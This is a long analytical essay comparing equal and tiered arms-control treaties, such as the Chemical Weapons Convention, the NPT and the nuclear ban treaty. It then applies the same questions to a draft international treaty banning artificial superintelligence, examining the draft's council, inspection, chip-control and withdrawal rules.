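The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists twelve national delegations that spoke on Article XI, including Russia, China, Iran, Britain and the United States. The conference then noted a progress report and went on to other business. In March 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement and China (2026) repeated the demand for "non-discriminatory implementation" to the Executive Council in almost the same words.

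The exporters haven't changed their position either. At its June 2026 meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (2026) agreed that controls like its own provide the confidence that trade in sensitive goods needs. It welcomed Albania and Montenegro, which in 2025 became the first countries since Kazakhstan in 2015 to promise to follow its rules without joining. Its members also discussed their worries about weapons activity in several countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia and Iran belong to the convention and North Korea doesn't, which shows that the group gives membership little weight when deciding which states to distrust.

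The United States imposed sanctions on Sudan without an OPCW investigation, which is the kind of action critics of unilateral measures fear. allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Sudan told the November 2026 conference that a national committee had begun to check the allegations. Neither a government's investigation of itself nor a penalty that one member imposes on another on its own evidence will convince many people.

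Exporters denied India nuclear technology for decades after its 1974 test, but India now helps write the export-control lists for chemicals. At the 2025 conference, India (2025) still called for "non-discriminatory implementation" of the convention. The United States said in its statement that some countries in the export-control groups "selectively criticize them", and it may have meant India among others.

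### The four that stay outside

South Sudan seems to have no objection to the convention. In December 2013 the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, said that South Sudan, Angola and Myanmar were preparing to join (Jewish Journal, 2013). Civil war broke out in South Sudan a few days later. Angola and Myanmar have since joined, but South Sudan has not. It sends observers to the annual conference and made a statement there in 2025.

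North Korea has not said that the convention is unfair. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), it gave no formal response to the agency's invitations or attempts to make contact. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Trade limits have little effect on the country because it is already under heavy sanctions.

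Israel signed the convention on the day it opened, 13 January 1993, but has never ratified it. Its foreign ministry argued in 2013 that some of its neighbours had used chemical weapons or were working on them, and had said they wouldn't join even if Israel did. Syria joined that autumn, and Üzümcü suggested Israel could now reconsider. But the undeclared bombs and rockets found in Syria this year suggest that Israel was right not to rely on a neighbour's membership. Israel probably also stays out to avoid a challenge inspection near its nuclear reactor at Dimona.

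Egypt's reason for staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention concerns nuclear weapons. Egypt joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state, while Israel stayed out and is generally thought to have nuclear weapons. According to NTI, Egypt refuses to join the chemical convention in protest at those weapons, and the Institute for Security Studies reports that it wants Israel to join the NPT first, as a non-nuclear state. From Cairo's point of view, Egypt has already given up one kind of weapon that Israel kept, and the chemical convention would take away another. Even Israel's ratification of the chemical convention would not satisfy Egypt, because equal terms on chemical weapons would leave the larger inequality in nuclear weapons unchanged.

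The protest may also be convenient for Egypt, which used gas in Yemen between 1963 and 1967 and, by staying out, avoids having to declare any stock it still has. But its refusal fits a wider pattern, since it has also signed the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention without ratifying either.

Other Arab states, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Lebanon, have the same complaint about Israel and joined anyway. An inequality in one field can give a government a reason to refuse an equal treaty in another, but most governments in the region decided the reason wasn't good enough. Egypt has held out for more than thirty years without getting Israel to change its nuclear policy.

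## Whether equal treaties win wider acceptance

Egypt belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but not to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), while India and Pakistan belong to the CWC but not to the NPT. Israel, North Korea and South Sudan now belong to neither, and every other UN member belongs to both. The NPT, which has two classes of member, has therefore attracted almost exactly as many states as the CWC, which has one. This counts against the view that equal terms bring wider membership and better compliance.

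The table compares the NPT with four equal-obligation treaties. The newest is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban treaty), which forbids every member from having nuclear weapons. The years to 150 members are approximate and counted from the date each treaty opened for signature.

| | NPT | Biological convention | Chemical convention | Test ban | Nuclear ban treaty |
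|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 1968 | 1972 | 1993 | 1996 | 2017 |
| Terms | Tiered | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Members | 191, counting North Korea | About 190 | 193 | 179 ratifications, not in force | 75 |
| Years to 150 members | 24 | 31 | 10 | 13 | Not reached |
| Withdrawals | North Korea | None | None | Russia revoked its ratification | None |
| Best-known breaches | Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran | Soviet Union | Syria | None established | None known |
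| Possessors inside | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | None admitted | Eight, all of which destroyed their declared stocks | Britain, France | None |
| Possessors outside | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | None admitted | North Korea; possibly Egypt and Israel | The other seven nuclear-armed states | All nine nuclear-armed states |

How quickly a treaty gains members seems to depend more on the period than on whether its terms are equal. The CWC and the Biological Weapons Convention both have a single class of member. The CWC reached 150 members in less than half the time the NPT took, but the Biological Weapons Convention took longer than either. The CWC opened for signature just over a year after the Soviet Union broke up, when the NPT was also growing quickly. Nearly forty states joined the NPT between 1990 and 1995, many of them newly independent.

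The CWC also has a somewhat better compliance record than the NPT. One CWC member is proven to have used gas, while four NPT members are known to have worked on nuclear weapons in secret. But perhaps the largest breach of all was of an equal treaty. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then went on developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the convention's lack of inspectors. Inspectors don't catch everything, though. It was an Iranian opposition group that revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Still, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its inspections.

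Military value may explain more of the pattern in the table than fairness does. Governments had begun to give up chemical and biological weapons before any treaty required it. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the United States had decided to scrap most of its older chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. States that have a weapon can easily accept equal terms once they no longer much want it. Low military value may therefore explain both why these treaties are equal and why so many states joined them. Five treaties on three kinds of weapon are too few to separate this explanation from fairness.

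The 1997 landmine convention is a small test, because its terms continued to bind every member alike while mines became more valuable to some of them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia.

### The nuclear ban treaty

A better comparison keeps the weapon the same and sets the NPT against the nuclear ban treaty.

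In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the ban on nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the talks. The treaty forbids members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile or use nuclear weapons, or to threaten to use them. Its design resembles the CWC's. It has one class of member, and it could take effect once any 50 states had ratified it, so it entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join first and destroy them on an agreed timetable. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destruction, the same as the CWC's.

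The treaty has 75 members and a further 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, pointed out that together they make up a majority of the world's countries. None of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Among them, South Africa comes closest to being a former possessor that chose to disarm. It built a few bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991.

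Fewer than half of the non-nuclear states have joined the ban, which is more surprising than the absence of the nuclear powers, who would have to give up their arsenals. Nearly all the non-nuclear states had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty would require little more of most of them. Some depend on an ally's arsenal and think they would have to give up its protection if they joined. But many others in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no such ally and haven't joined either. The NPT, by comparison, had about a hundred members nine years after it opened.

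However, this comparison is unfair to the newer treaty. A state that joined the NPT in the 1970s got its neighbours' promise to stay non-nuclear, with inspectors to check it. By 2017 nearly every state already had that, and the ban could add only a rule that the nuclear powers had refused to accept. A fair test would require the equal treaty to have come first. The ban's supporters also judge success by whether nuclear weapons become unacceptable. The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said in November 2026 that keeping them forever without ever using them "defies credibility". Membership counts can't show whether the ban's supporters are changing minds in Moscow or Washington.

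### Two review conferences in 2026

Members of the nuclear weapons ban held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that their declaration called deterrence a "fallacy" and urged all states outside the treaty to join.

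The NPT's members had met for four weeks that spring without reaching agreement. Their president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the eight-page draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. Arms Control Today reports that the main obstacle was paragraph 15, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also objected that a later draft had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The two delegations had already clashed on the first day over whether Iran could be one of the conference's 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

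Both sides could appeal to equal treatment. Paragraph 15 repeated a duty that every non-nuclear member already has, but named only Iran. Iran could also complain that a member allowed to keep nuclear weapons, and a state that had never joined, had bombed sites Iran had opened to inspectors. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and many states, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern about the breach. A treaty with a single class of member would not have prevented this quarrel, which was about whether Iran was keeping a promise that nearly all the other states had also made.

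The other sources of discontent have more to do with the two classes. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years (Messmer 2026). The non-nuclear members can hardly see this as progress on Article VI. Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime", and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still sees divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Yet members repeated their general support for the treaty at the conference, and the discontent hasn't led to a string of withdrawals. States that dislike the NPT's inequality evidently still prefer it to no treaty.

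The contrast between the two conferences is weak evidence about the effect of equal terms. The nuclear ban's members agreed easily because every government that believes in nuclear deterrence had stayed outside. Rivals struggle to agree even when they belong to an equal treaty. The chemical convention's last two review conferences, in 2018 and 2023, also ended without an agreed final document, with members split over Syria.

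### How governments vote and bargain

Membership is a crude measure of support, because a government may favour a treaty and take years to ratify it, or ratify it and then ignore it. Colombia signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, but still hadn't ratified it in 2022. The government had other priorities, and the constitutional court had rejected a first attempt at ratification on procedural grounds.

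*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse, 2022) measures support through votes in the UN General Assembly. Risse and a student assistant read 1,178 resolutions adopted between 1994 and 2017 and judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control. About three quarters clearly strengthened it, and on those a yes vote scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. Risse scored mixed resolutions differently and left out about a tenth of all the resolutions because they were mainly about something else.

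Most resolutions pass by large majorities, so the average score was 0.939. Japan scored highest, at 0.980. The United States scored lowest, at 0.808, with a low of 0.742 under George W. Bush. Resolutions on nuclear weapons averaged 0.907, while those on conventional weapons and those on chemical and biological weapons both averaged about 0.98. This fits the idea that states resist limits on the weapons that matter most to them. But only the nuclear field has a tiered main treaty, so a defender of equal terms could cite the same figures.

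Many scholars expect a state with a dangerous rival to oppose arms control because it wants more weapons. Risse (2024) tested this in *External threats and state support for arms control* using regression, a statistical method that compares states while allowing for other differences between them, such as wealth, democracy and alliances. He found that rivalry had no significant effect on support. He suggests that rivalry may not matter, or that two effects cancel out, because a threatened state wants more weapons but a treaty would also restrict its rival.

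The result changed when the rival was a major power, which Risse defines as China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain or the United States. Weaker states with such a rival scored about 0.01 lower, which equals moving one step, such as from yes to abstention, on two resolutions in every hundred. Major powers with a major-power rival showed no clear change. Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises his explanation that major powers can shape a treaty to restrict their rivals more than themselves, so weaker states expect to lose by it. To check this, Risse looked at major powers with weaker rivals and found that they supported arms control more than other major powers did.

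If Risse is right, a weak state has reason to welcome a treaty that a strong rival can't bend, and this is the best statistical argument for equal terms. But he didn't sort the resolutions by whether they treated states alike, so the cause of the voting gap is unproven. States whose rival is the United States may vote against Western proposals for reasons unrelated to the proposals' terms. The gap is also small, about a seventh of the 0.07 or so by which owning nuclear weapons lowered a state's score, and General Assembly votes don't commit states to anything. In other work described by the Peace Research Center Prague, Risse found that democracies support nuclear arms control only when democracies lead it, though they back limits on conventional weapons whoever proposes them. A drafter can't satisfy a preference about sponsors with neutral wording.

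*Bargaining over Weapons* comes closer to testing fairness itself. It compares twenty arms-control negotiations, ten between two parties and ten among many. Fair procedure went with more effective results in the two-party talks, though about half of those cases accounted for most of the effect. In the multilateral talks, fair procedure made no clear difference, but a fair distribution of gains and burdens went with more substantial agreements. That is encouraging for equal-obligation treaties, but it comes from ten cases, and a fair distribution need not be an identical one. The study also doesn't show which came first, and governments that already want a strong treaty may find it easier to share its burdens fairly. Druckman and Albin found that equality was the principle most closely linked to lasting peace agreements, but peace agreements settle wars and don't ask anyone to give up a class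 of weapon for good.

Other researchers have studied whether the NPT's inequality makes states more likely to seek the bomb. Scheinman (2021) describes NPT members as divided into rigid camps on whether progress in disarmament affects other countries' willingness to support non-proliferation. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, argues that security, economic and political factors drive other states' decisions and that American nuclear policy has little effect on them. If he is right, smaller American arsenals would not have won the treaty more support. But Tannenwald's claim is mostly about cooperation, such as accepting stricter inspections, rather than about whether states seek a bomb. A country may resent the NPT and refuse new rules without ever wanting a nuclear weapon.

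Researchers disagree about whether the NPT has worked. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen quantitative studies with mixed results and discusses whether statistics can ever settle the question. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. A government that has already decided against the bomb loses nothing by joining, so the treaty may not be the cause of its later restraint. The same problem affects equal treaties. Many of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would never have made such weapons anyway.

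### What the public thinks is fair

Governments also have to persuade legislators and voters, who may not mean the same thing by fairness. Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2020), in *What's Fair in International Politics?*, surveyed 1,005 American adults in 2014 and compared their judgements of unfair behaviour in everyday life with their views on foreign policy. Some respondents cared mainly about equality, meaning that everyone ends up with the same. Others cared mainly about equity, meaning that people get out what they put in, and some cared about both. Those who stressed equity were more bothered by allies who don't pay their share, and less willing to support American involvement abroad when that happens.

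The distinction between equality and equity matters for an equal ban, although the survey didn't ask about one. Under the chemical convention, the United States destroyed more than 27,000 tonnes of weapons at its own expense, and Luxembourg destroyed none. Someone who judges by equality is satisfied because both countries end up without chemical weapons, while someone who judges by equity sees that one country paid for a benefit both enjoy. Identical terms may therefore please voters in states without the weapon and annoy some voters in states that have it, whose legislatures must approve the treaty.

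In *Individuals or Issues?*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019) report an experiment on broken agreements, with about 1,850 respondents in each of the United States and Germany. Each respondent read about a country that had promised five years earlier to cooperate with their own. The experiment randomly varied the subject, from trade to nuclear weapons, and whether the country had broken its word. Respondents then said whether their government should end the cooperation and whether it should respond in kind. They were more willing to respond in kind to trade or investment restrictions than to breaches on any other subject, including weapons. This is mildly good news for weapons bans, since one violation need not turn the public in other countries against the rule. But Germany has no nuclear weapons and the United States has thousands, so a question about developing them means something different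 in each country.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Public Support for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) reports a survey of five countries. More than 85 per cent of respondents in each country favoured a new arms-control treaty with Russia, but more than a third in each thought the best argument against one was that Russia would cheat. A treaty with equal terms but weak inspection would not address that objection.

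None of these surveys compared responses to equal and tiered versions of the same ban. A researcher could do this quite cheaply by telling half the sample that a few countries would keep what they already had and the other half that nobody would. The answers would need careful interpretation, though, because Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf find that most people know little about arms control and judge it by simple rules of thumb, so experts and politicians can easily shift their opinions. Respondents might call a tiered treaty unfair when they first read about it, then accept it once a leader they trust defends it.

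## Judging a draft AI prohibition by the same questions

None of those surveys asked people to choose between an equal ban and a tiered one, though campaigners, researchers and officials have already proposed both kinds of limits for advanced AI.

### Who wants limits, and on whom

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, over 50,000 by the AI Safety Newsletter's count, want a prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, illustrates their political range with Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in The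 Decoder, called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures and not a ban "in the usual sense". Under either description, the same condition would apply to every developer in every country.

Governments have been more cautious. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a framework of shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He asked governments to develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also said that AI models must not evolve faster than people's capacity to control their safety. That principle could justify a ban, but the measures he listed don't include one.

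Other plans would let a few countries keep developing AI while holding the rest back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe one group of plans as "race ahead while slowing opponents" and cite a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported it. This arrangement would be tiered, and it would lack even the NPT's vague promise that the privileged states will one day disarm.

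American export controls already work somewhat like this. In June 2026 the Trump administration used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to switch the models off for everyone. The next month, employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the opposite, tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

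### The same ban for everyone

The fullest draft of a ban so far is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They published it in November 2025 with notes on each of its fifteen articles, and MIRI's *Summary* condensed it in May 2026. The drafters think ASI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it, so they want to stop its development everywhere, possibly for decades.

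Article I commits each member not to develop or deploy ASI, or seek to, and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It names no country and makes no exception. Article II defines ASI as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely wait for proof that an AI had this ability, the draft treats unauthorised training beyond certain limits as an attempt to build ASI. The limits are counted in FLOP, the arithmetical operations used to train a model.

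| Training run | Rule for every member |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²² but within those limits | Report it, obtain approval, accept monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. Together they could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The draft requires members to keep any larger group of chips at a declared site, where inspectors can check how the owners use them. It also restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient chips, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Members may still develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis.

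The draft passes the first of the seven questions because its central ban gives every state the same rights and duties. But its numerical limit needs updating, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's complete ban. If the computation needed to train a given model kept falling threefold each year, after two years developers could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that had previously needed nine times as many. Somebody has to keep lowering the limit, so it matters a great deal who has that power.

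### Models and chips that already exist

No country has ASI, so there are no possessor states and no banned systems to destroy. A ban adopted before anyone builds ASI would not need to give some states special status, as the NPT does for five nuclear-weapon states. But some companies have models and chips that brought them part of the way to ASI, and the draft mostly lets the owners keep both.

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the draft, the owners could keep running and selling these models and train them further within the 10²³ limit, but nobody could lawfully train a new model of the same size. The table shows the largest model, measured by training operations, that each of three hypothetical members could use under different rules.

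| Rule, worded identically for all | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | None |
| The draft: keep old models, train nothing new above 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Retire every model above 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Keep old models and license them to all members | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Under the draft, the third member can catch up with the second, but neither can catch up with the first, which keeps a hundredfold lead. The restriction on research also stops either of them from closing the gap with better methods. The gap is smaller in practice because anyone can download many of the older models, but companies usually don't offer their best ones for download.

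In its treatment of models, the draft resembles the test ban, which preserves an existing advantage. Requiring countries to destroy their models, as the chemical convention requires for weapons, would hardly work, because owners can copy a model file as easily as old test data and inspectors could never be sure that every copy was gone. Inspectors can count chips and watch their destruction, as they can with chemical shells. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the world's AI chips, which might leave a cheating country a decade or more from being able to build ASI. They decided that this wasn't worth the loss of safe uses, such as running existing chatbots, as long as inspectors could monitor the chips. Their treatment of chips therefore looks most like the chemical convention's treatment of civilian factories, which stay with their owners and admit inspectors.

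Inspection would burden some owners more than others. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent could stay in place once it had the necessary safeguards. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 of these chips would have to move them to shared sites and use them remotely. MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect universities as well as companies.

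The drafters were lenient towards old models because, in August 2025, they thought that running any existing AI could do little to bring ASI closer. They add that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, a treaty must control its use too. Their assumption has held up poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Miotti reports that the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If the treaty had taken effect that month, one American company could lawfully have kept this capability while every other member was forbidden to develop it.

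### A council of two

Article III creates an Executive Council whose founding members are the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, and appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body that coordinates inspections. It acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. It may admit other states, but according to MIRI's summary it would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of these two.

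Other members can express their views in several ways, none of which gives them a vote that can overrule the two. Each sends a representative to the division that defines forbidden research, and any member may suggest amendments. The council may invite some of them to its debates, and all may attend a review conference every three years.

Amendments to the draft treaty would bind every member as soon as the council agreed on them. Even the NPT is more equal, since an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all its members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, and binds only the states that ratify it. Under the general law of treaties, too, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this one would. A state that joined would therefore consent in advance to rules that the United States and China had not yet written.

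The two could use this power to make the central ban unequal. The technical body may authorise training above the limit for activities it considers safe, unless a council member objects, and the council could amend the treaty to let its own members train models that other states may not. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it. This is plausible while the two distrust each other, but rivals can also have a common interest against other states. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT together while they were rivals.

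The council would also decide when to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers leaving the decision to a panel of experts, but expects governments to disagree with the panel over how to weigh, for example, mass unemployment against AI that escapes human control. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. If all members helped to choose its staff, this would take that decision away from the two states with the most to gain from starting again.

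Under the draft, only council members would pay for the regular budget. Thomas Müller's work on unequal burdens suggests that other states would probably accept this. But the states that pay would also hold privileged seats, and states that don't pay can't protest by withholding money.

Taiwan would be in the oddest position. Inspectors would need to monitor the factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, but Taiwan probably couldn't join as a state. The paper suggests a separate arrangement like the one under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants. Beijing would then have a veto over the body that monitored Taiwan's most important industry, and Taiwan would have no seat on it.

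The articles mention entry into force but contain no rule for it, so they don't specify whose ratification the treaty would require. But the authors think no agreement is viable without both the United States and China.

### Whom the inspectors could check

A training run between 10²² operations and the upper limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The requirement is reciprocal between the two countries, since a laboratory in California would need a Chinese signature. A laboratory in Brazil would need both signatures, but no Brazilian inspector would have a say over a laboratory in California. The technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing.

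Under the draft, any member could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. This is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows about five days. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the draft doesn't stop a council member from voting on an inspection of itself. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, while Kenya could not. The council also couldn't find the United States or China in breach of the agreement without that country's consent.

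The two would watch each other with satellites and spies, which the draft protects from interference. That might satisfy them, but other members would mostly depend on what one of the two chose to reveal about the other.

The technical body could also give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. The authors acknowledge that this might damage the agreement if states saw it as unfair. States probably would, because the largest military data centres presumably belong to the largest powers.

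Article VII mentions chips that the council could switch off remotely if inspectors couldn't verify their use. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, supported making a "kill switch" a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Under the draft, the United States and China could together disable Barbados's chips, but neither would have to let Barbados cut off its companies' models.

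### Outsiders, force and withdrawal

The draft gives states a strong reason to join. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders of AI chips, or of the machines that make them, would have a presumption of denial. Outsiders would also need permission to buy ordinary chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer, which include the processors in most phones. They could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, but the draft does not give them the three years' grace that the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

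Members would not be equal buyers either. A sale of chip-making machines from one member to another needs the council's consensus, which depends on whether the buyer seems likely to divert the machines or leave the treaty. In effect, this creates a suppliers' club of two inside the treaty. It is more open than the Australia Group because the treaty states the rule, but a refused buyer could appeal only to the council that refused it.

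Article XII allows any member to act against a state or group that is developing ASI, whether or not the state has joined. Members should try sanctions and diplomacy first, unless there is no time. After that they may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat has ended, and other members promise not to retaliate. Every member has this right, but few have the means to use it. The council reviews each attack afterwards, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

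Scher and colleagues note that most treaties leave such threats unstated. They prefer to write the threat down because a clear threat deters better and the text can then limit it. One of their precedents is the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites by Israel and the United States in June 2025, which many non-nuclear states would be unlikely to see as equal treatment. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers striking first. A new treaty also can't take away the Charter rights of a state that hasn't joined it, so it wouldn't make an attack on such a state any more lawful.

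A member may leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Afterwards it remains open to attack if it works on ASI. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its nuclear programme, and they could not readily find an earlier withdrawal clause that went this far. The clause binds every member, but it is hard to imagine who would make the United States or China give up its chips. The drafters mention switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but left them out of the draft.

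Finke recommends only four months' notice, because companies have built a data centre for training advanced models in about that time. If an outsider began to catch up, members would need to be able to respond before it overtook them. Finke also argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that restricts their freedom too much, which counts against both the surrender of chips and the long notice.

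### Do the leaders give up most?

The proposal defends the two-state council on the practical grounds that the United States and China lead the field, neither will trust the other without its own checks, and fewer decision-makers can respond faster. It predicts that other powerful states will join only if doing so serves their own security and economic interests, and it leaves the council's final membership to negotiation.

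A defender can add that the draft favors small states in one respect, because the leaders in AI would give up the most. The United States would lose its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. The research ban would fall hardest on the roughly 5,000 researchers they count at the top AI companies, and the chip limits on the firms that have bought the most chips. A country without an AI industry would give up almost nothing.

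That argument is weaker than it looks, because the leaders would keep their existing models and most of their chips, and stopping them from going further would also mean stopping the others from catching up. The leaders would still give up more money, though, and only their plans would change immediately.

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, also replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas an ASI that nobody can control threatens everyone equally and would destroy its own builder. If that is right, a ban deprives nobody of anything worth having. Miotti likewise argues that no country has an interest in anyone building ASI, itself included. Singh's complaint about nuclear apartheid, by contrast, assumed that nuclear weapons made their owners safer.

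But governments that doubt the danger, or think it further off, will see the ban as the loss of a valuable technology. Even governments that accept the danger may want the less powerful systems that the draft also restricts. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan backed calls to slow the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president called at the same meeting for a UN convention on AI, which would presumably give every state a seat in the talks. In Barbados, Mottley said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, and that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The draft would let countries use AI, but much of their building and testing would depend on two foreign governments.

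Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai the same month that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how the United States and China build, test and govern the technology. A treaty run by those two countries would slow their race but would not resolve this complaint.

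Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, compares today's offers of AI with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology, and asks whether poorer countries will own AI or rent it. The draft does not clearly settle this. Its preamble mentions preserving access to AI's benefits, but the draft has no counterpart to the technology-sharing provisions in the NPT's Article IV or the chemical convention's Article XI. Members may buy chips if they can afford them. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports warnings that advanced computing is becoming concentrated in rich economies, and a right to buy chips would do little to prevent that.

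Participants in the Barbados summit proposed that governments, businesses and charities fund shared regional pools of AI chips. These would suit the draft quite well, because a pool in one declared building is easier to inspect than many small clusters. Adding them would cost the leaders money but reduce their security very little.

### What equal terms would cost

A drafter could remove most of the unequal clauses, though each change has a price.

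| Inequality in the draft | Possible change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two council members with vetoes | Add elected seats for each region and abolish the veto | Slower decisions; the United States and China may refuse to join |
| Only American and Chinese inspectors approve training | Let the technical body's own staff approve it, whatever their nationality | Each rival loses a direct check on the other |
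| A council member can block an inspection of itself | Let inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council object, without the accused voting | Foreign inspectors may enter military data centres |
| Owners keep their existing models | Make them license the models to all members on the same terms | Dangerous abilities spread, and companies lose control of their products |
| Outsiders need permission to buy any advanced chip | Restrict only AI chips and the machines that make them, after a year's notice | Outsiders can stockpile during the year |
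| Powerful members can strike first and judge themselves later | Require two thirds of the members to approve an attack | Delay, and a warning to the target |
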